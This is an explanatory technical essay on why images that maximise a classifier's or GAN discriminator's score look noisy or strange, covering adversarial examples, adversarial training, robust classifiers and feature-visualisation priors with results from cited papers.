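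Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fed 10,000 images of random noise to a digit classifier and counted an error whenever it gave any digit a probability above 50%. With a softmax output, the error rate was 98.35%, and the average confidence on these errors was 92.8%. When they replaced the softmax with ten separate yes-or-no outputs, which don't compete, the error rate fell to 68%. Competition between classes therefore explains a good part of the false confidence, but far from all of it.

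### How tiny changes add up

In the same paper Goodfellow and colleagues explain where the rest might come from. Take a class score that is a plain weighted sum, w·x, and add a small pattern η to the image. The score changes by w·η. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the most effective pattern moves each value by exactly ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by

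ε × m × n,

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. The largest change to any pixel stays at ε however large the image is, but the effect on the score grows with n.

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 0.007, which in the paper's demonstration on GoogLeNet matches the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Changing every input value by ε is invisible, but if the changes follow the signs of the weights, the score rises by about 10.5. That multiplies the class's odds over a rival with an unchanged score by more than 30,000. Random changes of the same size, also invisible, would usually shift the score by only about 0.03, because most of them cancel.

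Goodfellow and colleagues argue that common networks, though not weighted sums, behave much like them because engineers choose nearly linear parts to make training easier. To test this, they moved each pixel by ε according to the sign of the gradient, a single step called the fast gradient sign method. On digits with pixel values between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.25, a network built from linear pieces misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A radial basis function network, which responds only near a stored template, had an average confidence of 1.2% on its mistakes and made no errors on the noise images.

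Goodfellow and colleagues also used this argument against Nguyen and colleagues. If scores are nearly linear, finding a high-scoring image should not take thousands of generations of evolution. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a single gradient step from random noise produced an image with the desired label 75.3% of the time, averaged over the classes. The results still looked like noise. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the rich patterns in the evolved images came from the encoding and were not needed to get the desired label. Some of the structure in any maximum-score image may likewise come from the search rather than from what the network has learned.

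*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* treats a network as linear around each image, but later measurements rule out strict linearity. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes an exact way to find where a network switches from one linear formula to another along a line through image space. The original image and its altered version lay in different linear regions, and the network switched formulas significantly more often along the direction of the fast gradient sign method than along a random direction. These results do less to weaken the argument that many small effects add up, which only requires the score to keep rising along the direction, however many linear regions the line crosses.

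If small changes are enough, the final image should depend heavily on where the search starts. *A Note on the Inception Score* (2018) shows this in an experiment designed to criticise the Inception score, a measure of image quality. The score is high when a particular ImageNet classifier labels each image confidently and the labels are varied, and its maximum is 1,000 for 1,000 classes. The experiment maximised that classifier's probability for each class in turn. The score reached 986 when the search started from uniformly random images and 900 when it started from the output of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10. The images that started from the GAN's output looked realistic.

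Both runs used the same classifier and objective, so the realism must have come from the starting images. However, most of the results must have shown something other than their assigned class, because the GAN had learned pictures of ten classes and the search assigned labels from a thousand. A search that starts from a natural image can reach a very high class probability while barely changing what the image shows.

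### The discriminator compares real faces with generated ones

A face GAN's discriminator has seen little except faces, real or generated, so its score can't mean "face rather than something else". What it does mean follows from its training objective. At any one image x, that objective contributes

p_data(x) log D + p_gen(x) log(1 − D).

Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives p_data/D = p_gen/(1 − D), and solving for D gives the formula from Goodfellow and colleagues, p_data/(p_data + p_gen). The log-odds are log p_data(x) − log p_gen(x), which are highest for the kind of image that the generator most under-produces relative to the data.

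Suppose 10% of the training portraits show people with glasses but only 2% of the generated ones do, and that the generator makes no other mistakes. The best discriminator then gives 0.83 to every portrait with glasses and 0.48 to every portrait without. A search for the maximum would return a portrait with glasses, although 90% of the training portraits have none. If the generator learns to produce glasses 10% of the time, the best discriminator gives every portrait 0.5, so no portrait scores higher than any other.

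In *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024), Grissom, Lei and colleagues used the published discriminator of StyleGAN3, NVIDIA's face generator, without changing it, to score every photograph in the portrait collection it had been trained on. The 100 highest-scoring faces were light and brightly lit, and many had pink hair. The 100 lowest-scoring images were all dark. Raters labelled 74% of the top faces as white and none as Black. Scores rose steadily with brightness, even though very bright photographs are rare in the collection, and redness raised them further.

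Grissom and colleagues describe this as the model's notion of a human face, and they call the preference for pink and red pathological because those colours are uncommon in the training data. The formula suggests a different reading, because it compares real photographs with the generator's output. If StyleGAN3 rarely produces pink hair, a high score for it is correct. The same reasoning might explain why short-haired white men scored highest in their second collection of 1,043 photographs, even though earlier work had found that GANs of this family most often generate white women.

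Dark faces are harder to explain this way. The best possible discriminator would give them low scores only if the generator made them more often than they appear in the training data, which seems unlikely. An actual discriminator is not the best possible one, so it may have learned brightness as a shortcut. Counting pink hair and dark skin in a few thousand generated faces would help decide between these explanations, but Grissom and colleagues did not compare the scores with how often the generator produced each feature, and they tested only one trained model.

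Other researchers have followed the discriminator's gradient instead of ranking photographs by its score. Tanaka (2019), in *Discriminator optimal transport*, uses the trained discriminator to correct generated images. This improved standard measures of image quality for GANs trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But according to *Discriminator Contrastive Divergence* (2020), such searches pick up a lot of adversarial noise in high-dimensional image spaces, because training never explores images outside the generator's output. One would expect this weakness from the original proof, which leaves D undefined for those images.

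*Towards Efficient and Unbiased Implementation of Lipschitz Continuity in GANs* (2019) reports a toy experiment in which discriminators were trained to optimality to tell ten real photographs from ten noise images. Under the paper's own training method, the gradient at each noise image pointed to one of the ten photographs, while under a more common method it pointed to a blend of several. A discriminator's gradient can therefore lead from noise to a real image, at least when there are only ten images to learn.

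The closest experiment to a full maximisation comes from medical imaging. *Inferring a Third Spatial Dimension from 2D Histological Images* (2018) describes a method that adjusts a three-dimensional volume of stained tissue by gradient descent until a fixed discriminator classifies its projections as real. A real image of the tissue constrains the volume throughout, and the results are then used as additional fakes to train the discriminator. Nobody seems to have published the simplest version, which would adjust pixels without restriction to maximise the score from a trained face GAN's discriminator, and show the resulting image. Claims about what that image would look like therefore rest on theory and on these similar experiments.

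### Adversarial training and what it removes

The experiments so far mostly kept a standard classifier and varied the search. The reverse test keeps the search and varies the classifier, and the most informative variation has been adversarial training. Ordinary training lowers the average error on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average error on the worst version of each image within a small distance ε:

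minimise over the weights: E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ]

In practice, a few gradient steps on the pixels find an approximately worst perturbation δ, and training then updates the weights to correct the error. Each training step therefore includes a short version of the search that produces maximum-score images, and training makes the network resistant to it.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form of adversarial training in 2014, using a single gradient step to alter digits and giving clean and altered digits equal weight. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates of 86% to 90%, because random changes mostly cancel and seldom come near the worst case. The adversarially trained network was still badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% on its remaining mistakes. The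 weights in its first layer had become more localised and easier to interpret, an early hint that robustness changes which patterns a network relies on.

The two-class example with 3,072 pixel values shows why it would. The pattern that separates the classes has length 3 and is spread evenly, so it shifts each value by only about 0.05. A classifier that uses it is right 99.9% of the time. An opponent who may change each value by the same amount can cancel the pattern, and accuracy falls to 50%. If a pattern of the same length instead sits in nine pixel values, each shifted by 1, ordinary accuracy is again 99.9%, but the same opponent can only reduce it to 99.8%. If images contained both patterns, ordinary training would use both equally. Adversarial training would drop the spread-out one, and the maximum-score image would then show nine bright values that a person can see.

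In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues formally defined this distinction. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning f tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an opponent makes the worst allowed change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. It carries real information about the class, although people may not be able to see it.

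Their main experiment tested whether real classifiers use features like that. They took each CIFAR-10 photograph, chose a new class at random and changed the pixels very slightly, by a total length of at most 0.5, until a standard network assigned the new class. They then relabelled the photograph to match. To a person, nearly every new label is wrong, and a picture of a dog might be labelled "ship". A new network trained only on these altered photographs correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs with correct labels. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, training on the altered photographs gave 87.9% and training on the originals gave 96.6%.

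In a stricter variant, they replaced each label with the next class in a fixed order, so that all dogs received the same wrong label. If the new network relied on the visible content, it would consistently give the wrong answer, and it could learn the right one only from the slight changes. It still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The slight changes must therefore have contained patterns that occur in real photographs of the target class. Some of what looks like noise in a maximum-score image could then be evidence that the classifier has learned correctly, rather than an error far from the training data. The experiment does not show how much, because its images stayed very close to real photographs, while an unrestricted search moves far from them. Preetum Nakkiran also showed, in a reply published in 2019, that one can construct adversarial examples from which a new network learns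 nothing useful, so some adversarial directions are just errors.

### The same search on robust classifiers

The same group at MIT ran the search on robust networks in two further papers. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom and colleagues started from noise or an unrelated photograph and adjusted the pixels until the network's last internal layer responded as it did to a chosen target photograph. The result closely resembled the target for a robust network but looked nothing like it for a standard one. When they maximised single units of the robust network, starting from noise and without any image prior, recognisable patterns appeared.

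Santurkar and colleagues generated whole pictures in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). For each class, they fitted a normal distribution to the training images, drew a blurry starting image from it and took gradient steps to raise the classifier's score for that class. The resulting images showed recognisable animals and objects. Their Inception score on ImageNet was 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading GAN at the time, and 332 for real photographs. On CIFAR-10 it was 7.5, compared with 9.2 for BigGAN.

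The ImageNet comparison should be treated with caution, because a search that raises one classifier's confidence may also raise another's. *A Note on the Inception Score* had shown that images made by direct search can score 986, three times the score of real photographs. The problem is milder for Santurkar and colleagues, because their search did not target the network that computes the score. Better evidence than the comparison is that people can tell what the resulting pictures show.

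These results separate the effect of leaving out p(x) from the effect of the function the network learned, which the earlier experiments could not do. The search on the robust network still had no p(x) term and still pushed the network's response as high as it could within its limits. Only the learned function had changed, and the noise largely disappeared. Leaving out p(x) is therefore not enough on its own to produce noise, at least for a robust network. The standard network may not have extrapolated wrongly, though, because adversarial training also discards evidence that is valid but invisible, as Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment shows. A classifier that ignores such evidence has a different maximum even if both classifiers are correct about everything they use. In Santurkar and colleagues' case, the blurry starting image also contributed to the result, because it already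 had the typical colours and layout of the class.

Robust classification is still unsolved. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues reached a then-record accuracy of about 74% on CIFAR-10 when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. They estimated that human accuracy levels off near 90% on such images, partly because some attacks actually change what the picture shows.

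### Classifiers trained to model images as well

One can also train the classifier to give unrealistic images low scores. *Wasserstein Introspective Neural Networks* (2017) builds on a method that repeatedly uses gradient search on a classifier to generate false examples, then trains the classifier to reject them. This resembles the retraining that Nguyen and colleagues tried with digits, but it is meant to produce convincing images. Earlier versions of the method needed a sequence of 10 to 60 networks to synthesise good images, so a few rounds of correction are not enough to make the maxima look real.

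Grathwohl and colleagues gave the idea a probabilistic form in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model and You Should Treat it Like One* (2019). Their joint energy model reads the class scores as an unnormalised joint density:

p(x, c) = exp S(c, x) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the total probability equal to one. Dividing by the sum over classes gives the usual softmax for P(c | x), and a(x), the log of the summed exponentials, equals log p(x) up to a constant. *Classifiers as generators* assumes that this equality holds for an ordinary network that was never trained to satisfy it, whereas Grathwohl and colleagues train the network on log P(c | x) and log p(x) together. Training on log p(x) raises a(x) at real images and lowers it at images to which the model currently assigns high probability. Each training step finds those images by running a short noisy gradient ascent on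 a(x) over the pixels. The procedure was slow and often unstable.

On CIFAR-10 the joint model classified 92.9% of test images correctly, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary network of the same design, and its samples had an Inception score of 8.76. The model's raw score for a class is the log joint density up to a constant, so the image that maximises the score is that class's mode in pixel space. Grathwohl and colleagues generated their images using noisy steps that approximate drawing a sample, rather than by searching for that maximum.

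They did, however, run one search of the kind that fooled AlexNet. Starting from random noise, they raised the probability of "car" until it passed 90%. The image remained unrecognisable with the ordinary classifier but took on visible features of a car with the joint model. In both cases the search objective was P(c | x) and did not include the density p(x). The joint model's image was more recognisable because training had changed the class scores for inputs unlike real photographs.

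## Maximum-activation images made with an image prior, and what their oddities show

Adversarial training makes maximum-score images more natural by changing the classifier. Feature visualisation leaves the network unchanged and constrains the search instead. Its purpose is to show what a unit inside a trained network responds to, and an image full of noise does not help much with that, so researchers add an image prior. A common form is

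x = argmax [a(x) − R(x)],

where a(x), the activation, is the number that the chosen unit outputs for image x, and R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less like a photograph. The unit can be a class score or any unit in an earlier layer.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) places priors on a scale from an unconstrained search to one that can only choose among existing photographs. A stronger prior makes the image easier to read, but it also rules out images that the network might have responded to more strongly and makes it harder to tell whether a detail came from the network or from the prior.

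### Blur, jitter and frequency

The simplest priors penalise fine detail. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so penalising it reduces noise. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. Both methods also weaken the edges that real objects have, so some researchers use a bilateral filter, which smooths flat areas but keeps edges.

With jitter, the search instead shifts the image a few pixels in a random direction before each step, and often rotates or rescales it a little. This rules out patterns that activate the network only in one exact position. For example, if the image has stripes one pixel wide, a one-pixel shift swaps the light and dark stripes, so the next step tends to undo what the last one built. An eye 40 pixels wide remains because a one-pixel shift hardly changes it.

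Olah and colleagues combined jitter with a search in frequency space. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the frame to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel, and in photographs the broad waves are much stronger than the fine ones. Their search adjusts the waves instead of the pixels, after scaling each wave to its usual strength in photographs. If w is that usual strength and g is the gradient for the wave, a plain gradient step of size η changes the wave by

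η w² g.

If a wave's usual strength is inversely proportional to its frequency, then for equal gradients, a wave that repeats 50 times across the image changes 2,500 times more slowly than one that repeats once.

This scaling still allows every image, since any image is a combination of waves, and it leaves the maxima where they were. It changes only which local maximum the search reaches and how quickly. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether a long enough search over pixels would end at the same image, because their search was still improving even after very long runs. The scaling did seem to reduce the noise, though, even when they switched off every other constraint.

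The method works less well on newer classifiers. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them together. On average across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the resulting images had far more energy in the fine waves than photographs do.

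Their own method, MACO, fixes each wave's magnitude (its strength) at the average for that wave over ImageNet photographs, and searches only over the phases (the positions of the waves' crests). Fel and colleagues chose this approach because experiments on human vision had found that people recognise objects mainly by phase. At each step MACO also crops the image at random and adds some noise.

Fel and colleagues then removed these parts one at a time, using a transformer called FlexiViT. In the results below, the plausibility distance measures, inside a network, how far an image lies from real photographs of its class. FID compares the synthetic images with real ones as a group. For both, lower values mean more natural images.

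| Search | Class score | Plausibility distance | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed magnitudes, crops and noise | 5.05 | 617.9 | 208.1 |
| Fixed magnitudes, noise only | 8.18 | 680.1 | 299.2 |
| Fixed magnitudes, no crops or noise | 11.7 | 707.3 | 324.5 |
| Free magnitudes, with transformations | 3.22 | 673.3 | 259.0 |
| Free magnitudes, no transformations | 12.4 | 735.9 | 312.5 |

Crops and noise made the images more natural and cut the class score by more than half. Fixing the magnitudes without crops or noise lowered the score only from 12.4 to 11.7 and made the FID slightly worse, so a search can build unnatural patterns from phases alone. More natural images don't always score lower, since the full version of MACO beat the older method on the score and on both measures of naturalness.

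MACO's images also carried over better to other networks. Six other classifiers assigned the intended class to between 64% and 96% of the images made for FlexiViT, compared with 25% to 61% for the older method. But MACO cannot produce a picture with frequencies that photographs lack, and Fel and colleagues admit that an informative picture might need such frequencies, for example to reveal a false cue that the network relies on.

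### Generators and diffusion models as priors

A stronger prior restricts the search to images that another network can generate. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used a generator that turns 4,096 numbers into an image. It was trained to reconstruct photographs from their activations in one layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and to produce images that a discriminator would classify as real. The search adjusts these numbers to raise a unit's activation while keeping each within the range that photographs usually produce.

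The pictures looked almost real. Nguyen and colleagues took this as evidence that CaffeNet had learned the overall structure of objects, whereas the work on fooling images had suggested that such networks often learn only distinguishing details. They report that the structure does not come from the generator. Their result shows that the network responds strongly to whole objects, but a network that does so could respond just as strongly to scattered parts.

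Picture quality also depended on how well the generator matched the classifier. The same generator gave worse pictures for GoogLeNet than for CaffeNet, and worse still for ResNet, although GoogLeNet and ResNet classify photographs more accurately. A poor picture may therefore mean that the generator suits the network badly, or that the gradient weakens through a deeper network. Nguyen and colleagues chose the search settings that gave the best-looking pictures, and they found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its picture was.

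Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2024), in *DiG-IN*, replaced the generator with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that makes images from text prompts. They used a sampler that adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise and the text input at each step determine the image. They adjusted both by gradient ascent. To find a starting point, they used another network to list the objects in the training photographs that activated the neuron most, then generated pictures of those objects and kept the best one.

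This search can reveal fine differences between neurons. Augustin and colleagues found that four neurons in one ImageNet classifier all respond to water, but each to a different kind. Each neuron's average activation was between 12.7 and 18.2 on the images made for it, and at most 2.7 on the images made for any of the other three.

The same paper measured how much such a prior lowers the activation a search can reach. Starting from a photograph of a fiddler crab, the search through Stable Diffusion raised one neuron's activation from 2.24 to 5.74 and produced a realistic scene. An earlier method that changes the pixels directly reached 9.76, but with an image that Stable Diffusion would not draw. That image consisted mostly of artificial patterns, and the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" fell to zero.

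*High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a study of one family of neurons, gives the argument for weak priors. A search that starts from random noise changes a pixel only because the change activates the neuron more strongly, so the picture shows what causes the neuron's behaviour rather than what merely accompanies those causes. This is strictly true only without a prior, since even a blur changes pixels regardless of the effect on the neuron. The argument fails for most of the picture when the prior is a generator, because changing one latent number can alter the object, the lighting and the background together.

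### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, produced natural-looking pictures without a generator or generative training. They searched for images that score highly under CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns an image and a text each into a list of 512 numbers, and the similarity of the two lists measures how well the image fits the text. Raising an image's similarity to a given text is much like raising a class score.

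They write the image as a sum of components at different resolutions:

I = ½ + ½ tanh(P₁ + P₂ + … + P₂₂₄)

Here Pᵣ is a small picture of r by r pixels, enlarged to 224 by 224 before the components are added together. P₁ is a single colour, P₂ has four cells, and P₂₂₄ has the full detail. The tanh function keeps the result within the valid range of pixel values. The search adjusts all the components at once. At each of 100 steps, it makes 32 copies of the image, shifts them by up to 56 pixels and adds noise. It then averages the gradients from three versions of CLIP.

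Four runs on a prompt about a volcanic eruption in Iceland gave four different landscapes, each with a plume. The generated flags of several countries were recognisable but far from perfect. When the method started from the 512 numbers that CLIP computes for a photograph, rather than a prompt, it recovered the main objects, the layout and the colours.

Some of the quality comes from extra prompts. Without correction, a search guided by CLIP tends to write the prompt's words in the image, so Fort and Whitaker subtracted a fraction of the image's similarity to "Optical Character Recognition" from the score. They also subtracted similarity to "multiple exposure" to keep several images from being superimposed, and added phrases from computer graphics to improve the lighting.

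Fort and Whitaker compared three versions of the search, which helps separate CLIP's contribution to the realism from that of the way the image is written. Adjusting the pixels directly gave the usual noise. Adding the shifts, the noise and the three networks gave some structure but no coherent scene. A natural picture appeared only when they also added the sum of resolutions, with the networks and the target unchanged.

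The sum of resolutions can still represent any image that the pixel search can reach, including noise, because P₂₂₄ alone can. Like Olah and colleagues' frequency space, it changes how fast coarse patterns develop relative to fine ones. Suppose that the gradient is equal at every pixel and that each cell fills a block when its component is enlarged. The gradient for the single cell of P₁ is then the sum of the gradients at all 50,176 pixels, so that cell moves 50,176 times as far in one step as any pixel of P₂₂₄. If the gradient instead alternates in sign from pixel to pixel, the contributions cancel in P₁ and only the finest components move much.

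So the parametrisation can explain why the noise disappears. It probably also partly explains why the energy in Fort and Whitaker's pictures falls with the square of the frequency, as in photographs, which they present as a sign of naturalness. It cannot explain the content, because nothing in a sum of resolutions distinguishes Iceland from Cambridge or contains the cross on the Swiss flag. That information must have come from CLIP.

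Fort and Whitaker conclude that all discriminative models contain hidden "seeds of generation". Their text-to-image pictures all come from CLIP, which learned from captions rather than a fixed set of classes, and some versions of CLIP made particularly poor pictures for no obvious reason. Running the same search on an ordinary ImageNet classifier would test the general claim better, and running it on a network with random weights would show what the parametrisation contributes by itself. They also don't compare the similarity scores their natural pictures reached with those that noise reached. A search that stops after 100 steps may have found a good image for the prompt but missed others that score much higher.

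### High-frequency patterns

Feature visualisation without a prior produces fine, often grid-like noise. Olah and colleagues trace part of it to strided convolution and pooling, which many networks use to shrink an image. A convolution slides a small filter across the image, and a stride of two means that it skips every other position. If the filter is three pixels wide, every second pixel along a row falls under two positions of the filter, and the pixels in between fall under one. In two dimensions, some pixels fall under four positions, some under two and some under one. Back-propagation adds up the contributions from these positions, so the gradient has a checkerboard pattern regardless of the object being visualised.

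Olah and colleagues found checkerboards in the gradients they computed, but they say they don't fully understand the noise. Architecture can't be the whole cause, because robust classifiers of the same design show much less of it. The amount of pooling also predicts the noise poorly, since Fel and colleagues saw excess high frequencies in a vision transformer but not in VGG, an older network that pools five times. The regular grid therefore reflects something about the architecture, but the strength of the noise also depends on the learned weights. Some of the noise may be valid evidence that people can't see, as the experiments with relabelled photographs suggested.

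### Repeated eyes and heads

The most famous repeated eyes and animal heads come from DeepDream, a technique that Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka presented in *Inceptionism*, a 2015 Google blog post. DeepDream maximises the sum of the squared activations in a whole layer instead of the activation of one unit. The gradient of a square is proportional to the activation, so a unit that responds twice as strongly as another gets twice the weight in the next step. Repeated steps therefore turn a faint resemblance to an eye into an eye wherever it occurs in the image.

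Repetition also appears when the target is a single class, because many classifiers apply the same detectors everywhere in the image and average the responses before computing the class scores. Suppose a network divides the image into 49 positions, a dog-head detector outputs 20 wherever there is a head and 0 elsewhere, and the average has a weight of 5 in the score for "dog". One head then adds 2.0 to the score and four heads add 8.2, with no penalty for the extra heads.

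Sometimes the objective itself rewards repetition. A channel is the set of units that apply one detector at every position, so its average activation is highest when the pattern it detects fills the image. Szabó, Katona and colleagues used this objective in *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) and got patterns that repeated roughly every 4 to 120 pixels, in a network whose input is 224 pixels wide. The spacing differed between channels, but each channel's spacing tended to stay the same when they retrained the network on other images.

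The prior also affects how much these images repeat. Nguyen and colleagues compared generators that start from different layers of CaffeNet. The search produced highly repeated fragments when each number in the code described a small area of the image, and much more coherent objects when each number described the whole image. The classifier was CaffeNet in every case, so its scores did not force the repetition. One explanation they offer is that a search working on small areas separately cannot control whether the picture contains one robin or four. *The Mind's Eye* (Stergiou, 2021) suppresses the copies directly, using a mask that concentrates the changes near the centre of the image.

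A picture of a many-headed dog thus mostly shows how the network adds up evidence and how the search exploits this. It also shows one property of the learned concept, that the score for "dog" doesn't fall when a second head appears.

### Parts without a whole

A search for "bell pepper" with a weak prior may return pieces of shiny green skin scattered around the frame. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives two possible reasons. The network may have learned only local details such as the skin. Or it may have learned the whole pepper as well, but a search that changes pixels one by one can add more skin more easily than it can assemble a single pepper.

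Two experiments that did not use maximisation support the first explanation. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, a classifier that detects features in patches of 33 by 33 pixels and ignores where the patches lie. It cannot distinguish a pepper from the same pepper cut up and shuffled, as long as the patches stay intact. The correct class was still among its five highest scores for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, it did as well as AlexNet.

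BagNet shows that local details are enough to do well on ImageNet, but an ordinary network might still use shape. To test this, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed the pictures to people and to four standard networks. The figures below include only answers that matched the shape or the texture.

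| Observer | Answers that matched the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

They then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which keeps the outlines but makes the texture useless for classification. A new ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape in 81% of its answers. The architecture can therefore learn shape, and the original training photographs had made texture the easier choice. A version of BagNet limited to 9-by-9-pixel patches put the right class in its top five for 70% of ordinary photographs but only 10% of the repainted ones.

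Augustin and colleagues approached the same question by searching Stable Diffusion for images that a robust network would assign to a class and a standard network would not. These images kept the shape of the animal or object but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces with little texture. For one image of a cabbage, the robust network's confidence was 82% and the standard network's was zero.

Scattered parts are therefore the oddity that gives the best evidence of the learned concept, at least for the four standard networks from 2012 to 2015 that Geirhos and colleagues tested. The survey's second explanation also holds. CaffeNet responded strongly to whole objects once the search could draw them, so the lack of a whole object in a weakly constrained picture doesn't prove that the network doesn't use one.

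### The dumbbell with an arm

*Inceptionism* also contains the best-known example of context mistaken for the object. When Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka had a network produce images of dumbbells, the dumbbells had a muscular arm attached, probably because the training photographs seldom showed a dumbbell without someone lifting it. If the label "dumbbell" nearly always goes with an arm, an arm is good evidence for the label, and ignoring it would not make a classifier more accurate on those photographs.

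Nguyen and colleagues' picture of a lawn mower included grass, which they consider more informative than a photograph of a mower on a lawn. The photograph would contain grass whether or not the network responds to it, while a search need not add grass unless it raises the score. But their search used a generator trained on ImageNet photographs, where mowers usually stand on grass, so the generator could have added the grass even if it didn't raise the score.

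Augustin and colleagues dealt with this problem by raising and lowering a neuron's activation from the same photograph and measuring how the class probability changed. In a photograph of a fiddler crab, raising the activation added sand. Lowering it removed the sand and left the crab nearly unchanged, but the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" fell from 93% to 4%. Lowering the activation of a neuron for dry grass likewise reduced confidence in "prairie chicken" from 87% to 1%. They also started from a photograph of a fireboat and maximised a feature linked to great white sharks. The surface of the water changed and no part of a shark appeared, but confidence in "great white shark" rose from 2% to 29%.

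These results make it likely that the dumbbell's arm is part of what the network learned. Neither the architecture nor the search is biased toward arms. Whether this is an error depends on the task, since the arm helps classify photographs like those in the collection.

### Saturated colour

Maximum-activation images made without a prior often have glaring, unnatural colours. In photographs, the red, green and blue values of a pixel usually rise and fall together, so brightness varies much more than hue. A search over raw pixel values adjusts the three independently, so it changes hue as readily as brightness. Olah and colleagues measured how the colours vary together in the training photographs and rescaled the search to match. If brightness varies ten times as widely as a contrast between red and green, and the score is equally sensitive to both, a plain gradient step in the rescaled search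 changes brightness 100 times as much.

The evidence that this rescaling fixes the colours is mostly visual, and Olah and colleagues note that a fair comparison is hard because each version of the search needs its own settings. Overshooting probably also adds to the saturation. If a score keeps rising as a colour gets stronger, the search pushes the colour to the limit of the pixel range, just as it exaggerated the pattern in the example with two normal classes.

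Some of the colour comes from the network. When Szabó and colleagues retrained a classifier and repeated the same search, the patterns in the lower layers stayed the same but their colour schemes changed. So the hue can carry information about the learned weights, while the intensity of the colour mostly reflects the search.

### Several views in one image

A dog classifier has to recognise both a close-up of a face and a side view of the whole animal. Simonyan and colleagues' early images combined several such aspects of a class in one picture. Each aspect adds to the score, and nothing in the search for a single image keeps them apart. Runs that start from different noise often converge on similar results, so they don't reliably separate the aspects.

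Olah and colleagues made several images at once and added a term that rewards differences between them. For one neuron, the ordinary search had produced eyes under a curved outline, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the varied images had no eyes, and one had the curve upside down, but all of them showed fur. One of the photographs that activated the neuron was of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur, which fits a fur detector better than a head detector.

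For another neuron, the varied images showed cats, foxes and cars. The network learned this mixture, since the photographs that activate the neuron show the same three things. But a picture that fuses a dog's face with its profile is mostly a result of limiting the search to a single image. The extra term, which pushes the images to differ, can also introduce unrelated details, including eyes.

Maximizing a raw class score can produce an image that mixes similar classes as well as different views. According to the 2019 survey, a search for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the score for "impala" too, since the two antelopes look alike, and the impala score can even end up higher. Maximizing the softmax probability avoids this, but the search can then succeed by lowering the other classes' scores again. Olah and colleagues report that a strong learned prior solves that problem, because the search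 can then lower the other scores only by producing a different realistic image.

### Face neurons with and without a face generator

Szabó and colleagues' study allows the most direct comparison of a weak and a strong prior on faces. They took GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet and retrained it on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 portraits labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Then they searched for the maximum-activation images of channels in its top convolutional layer in two ways. The first search used Olah and colleagues' frequency space. The second ran through StyleGAN2, a face generator from NVIDIA, and looked for the latent

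w* = argmax [F(G(w)) − λ‖w − ŵ‖²],

where G(w) is the generated face, F is the channel's average activation on it, and ŵ is the centre of the generator's latent space. The search starts at ŵ, and λ sets how strongly the penalty holds it there.

The frequency-space search produced organic patterns with much of the complexity of faces. The same search on the same channels rarely gave anything similar before retraining, so the patterns came from the network. Face features began to appear after retraining on only 100 to 600 portraits. The comparison changed only the weights and kept the parametrisation fixed, which is the kind of control that Direct Ascent Synthesis lacks.

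The search through StyleGAN2 returned mostly believable portraits. With a small λ, they became caricatures with exaggerated features and unusual shapes. The generator removed the noise and fragments but not the exaggeration, as one would expect from a search that maximizes a score among faces.

Szabó and colleagues then compared the two kinds of picture. Distinctive facial features often appeared in both, so much so that the two seemed to show the same non-existent person. A feature shared by both probably comes from the channel. Other features appeared only with the generator. The portraits for a given channel could have the same gender in run after run, but the comparison suggested that this was an artefact of the search. Agreement between runs is weak evidence that a feature comes from the channel, because every run started from the same ŵ and differed only in the random noise that StyleGAN2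 uses for fine detail.

The comparison relies on visual judgement, and Szabó and colleagues warn that highlighting examples can become cherry-picking. None of these channels is a general face detector either, because the retraining used only portraits and so never required the network to tell a face from anything else.

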